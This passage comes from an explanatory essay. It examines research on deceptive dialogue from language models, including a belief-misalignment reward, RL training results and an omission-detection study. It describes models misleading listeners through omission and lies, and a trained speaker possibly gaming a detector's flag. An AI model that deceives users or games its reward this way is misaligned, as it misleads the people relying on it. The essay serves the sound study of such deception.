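The reward can cover the battery if someone also measures what the listener believes about it. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, do this with a measure they call *belief misalignment*. They describe the world as a list of $k$ features, each true or false, and compare the listener's beliefs about all of them before and after a conversation:

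$$R_{\text{misalignment}}=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl|\phi_i-b_i^{\text{end}}\bigr|-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl|\phi_i-b_i^{\text{start}}\bigr|\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is true and 0 if it is false, $b_i$ is the listener's belief about it, and $n$ is the number of messages from the speaker. A positive score means the conversation moved the listener away from the truth. The three replies about the laptop score −0.48, −0.18 and −0.93. Training a speaker to lower this score would favour the reply that mentions the battery.

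The score is less reliable as a test of whether a single reply misleads. The second reply makes the customer more wrong about the battery but still gets a negative score, because it improves the customer's belief about the price by more. The formula also gives no penalty when the speaker leaves alone a false belief that the listener already had. This omission matters less in training, because the listener's starting beliefs are the same whatever the speaker writes. For a fixed number of messages, the speaker that corrects the most still gets the best score.

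In one example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a charity worker talks at length about a planned community kitchen and doesn't mention that the charity has not yet helped 100 children. The conversation scores 0.25, which Abdulhai and colleagues attribute to the omission. But in the beliefs they list, the donor already thought the charity had helped 100 children before the first message, so this belief adds nothing to the score. The 0.25 comes from two other changes, including the donor ceasing to believe in the kitchen. That change looks more like an error in the model's estimate of the donor's beliefs than an effect of the omission.

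The researchers used four tasks, with language models in both roles:

- **House showing:** a seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house. The features are its size, garage, basement, backyard and whether the neighbourhood is quiet.
- **Nutrition:** a nutritionist recommends ways for a patient to have more energy.
- **Charity:** a charity worker asks for a donation of up to $2.
- **Deal or No Deal:** two players divide books, hats and balls that are worth different amounts to each of them.

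Another model estimated the listener's beliefs after each message. To test whether belief misalignment measures deception, the study compared it with ratings from 20 people, who scored 60 conversations for deception on a scale from one to five. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements and 0.74 for the total change in the listener's beliefs, whether towards the truth or away from it. With only 60 conversations, the confidence interval around 0.79 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, so this is weak evidence that belief misalignment matches the ratings better than total belief change does.

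The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the house-showing task, using 9,700 dialogue pairs. The table shows the seller's reward and belief misalignment, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base version | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
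| Supervised training on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) to lower misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Reinforcement learning lowered the score by 77.6% compared with the Instruct version and worked far better than telling a larger model to be honest. The seller's reward fell by about a quarter, though the paper describes the loss in task performance as insignificant. Some of that drop is expected, because a buyer who wants a backyard has good reason not to visit a house without one. Supervised training improved the score less but didn't reduce the seller's reward.

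The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because the scores were rescaled. Before rescaling, scores on this task generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If the researchers stretched that range evenly over 0 to 1, a conversation that didn't change the buyer's beliefs would score 0.67. The Instruct version's 0.49 would then mean that its buyers usually ended up with more accurate beliefs than before. The sellers would rank the same, but a 77.6% reduction in the score would not mean 77.6% less deception.

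It is also unclear whether the measure detects lying on this task. When Abdulhai and colleagues told eight models to lie about the house, the score rose for only three. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it fell from 0.68 to 0.47. The models may have ignored the instruction, the buyers may not have believed the lies, or the estimates of the buyers' beliefs may be poor. Human ratings of these conversations would help distinguish between these explanations.

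### Dependence on a known true state

Measuring belief misalignment requires a complete list of the relevant features and the truth about each one. In the house-showing task, the researchers had both because they invented the house. They appear to have kept its five features the same in all the dialogues they generated, although one published example describes a different house. If the features were the same throughout training, the seller could have lowered its misalignment score by learning to describe one particular house. Testing it on houses with other features would show whether it had learned to disclose each house's actual features.

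The formula also assumes that the speaker is certain. If a feature has a probability $p$ of being true and the listener's belief is $b$, the average distance from the truth is

$$p(1-b)+(1-p)\,b=p+(1-2p)\,b$$

This average distance is linear in $b$, so it is always lowest at $b=0$ or $b=1$. With $p=0.7$, a belief of 0.7 gives an average distance of 0.42, and a belief of 1 gives 0.30. A speaker that is 70% sure would therefore do best by making the listener certain, which is the overconfidence that calibration training is meant to remove. The measure is safe for a seller who knows the house, but training a model that answers from uncertain memory requires a proper scoring rule. Squaring each distance would give one, the Brier score.

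Linguistic calibration already has a proper reward and a simulated reader that can answer any question about a text. Training could combine the two approaches by attaching several questions to each paragraph instead of one, including some the user didn't ask. Product specifications, medical records and contracts could supply the questions and the true answers. In open conversation, somebody would first have to decide which unasked questions matter, because no reply can cover everything.

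A true statement can also mislead through what people associate with it. In an example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a seller truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, and the buyer assumes that it also has many bedrooms. The researchers left such connections between features out of their tasks because human annotators would have found them hard to judge. The remark about travellers and the laptop misleads in the same way, so the results don't show whether the training would prevent it.

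### Would readers notice an omission?

Readers can ask about an important omission, or complain to developers, only if they notice it. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how often people notice omissions and other errors in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw an image, a short description of a social situation, and a model's explanation of why the behaviour was or wasn't acceptable. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. Participants reported whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement and trust on seven-point scales.

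| Explanation | Participants who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About six in ten people missed the omission. Some of the 39.4% who reported an error were probably guessing, since 15.5% also reported one in sound explanations. Omissions lowered trust by 0.37 points, a statistically significant drop but less than half the effect of the other errors. Participants who missed an error of any kind trusted the model about as much as those who read a sound explanation (3.12 compared with 3.23), while those who noticed one rated their trust at 1.99.

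People reported errors in 40.5% of confidently worded explanations and 50.4% of hedged ones, though they trusted both almost equally. These figures seem to include explanations that had no errors, so part of the difference may come from fewer false alarms rather than more missed errors. Park and colleagues found that the effect was strongest for omissions.

The missing steps in this study differ somewhat from a missing fact about a laptop. Some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to state, which would make the omission harmless. But participants could also compare the explanation with the image and description in front of them. A customer who has never seen the laptop can't do this, so people may notice missing product facts even less often.

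Simulated listeners have the same weakness. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified 30–68% of the omissions and 70–94% of the contradictions. In a separate test, the checking model examined each explanation five times and still found only 42% of the omissions. With a prompt specifically about missing premises, it found 90% but also flagged half of the sound explanations. A speaker trained to avoid that flag could learn to spell out every obvious step, which would make the one fact readers needed harder to find.
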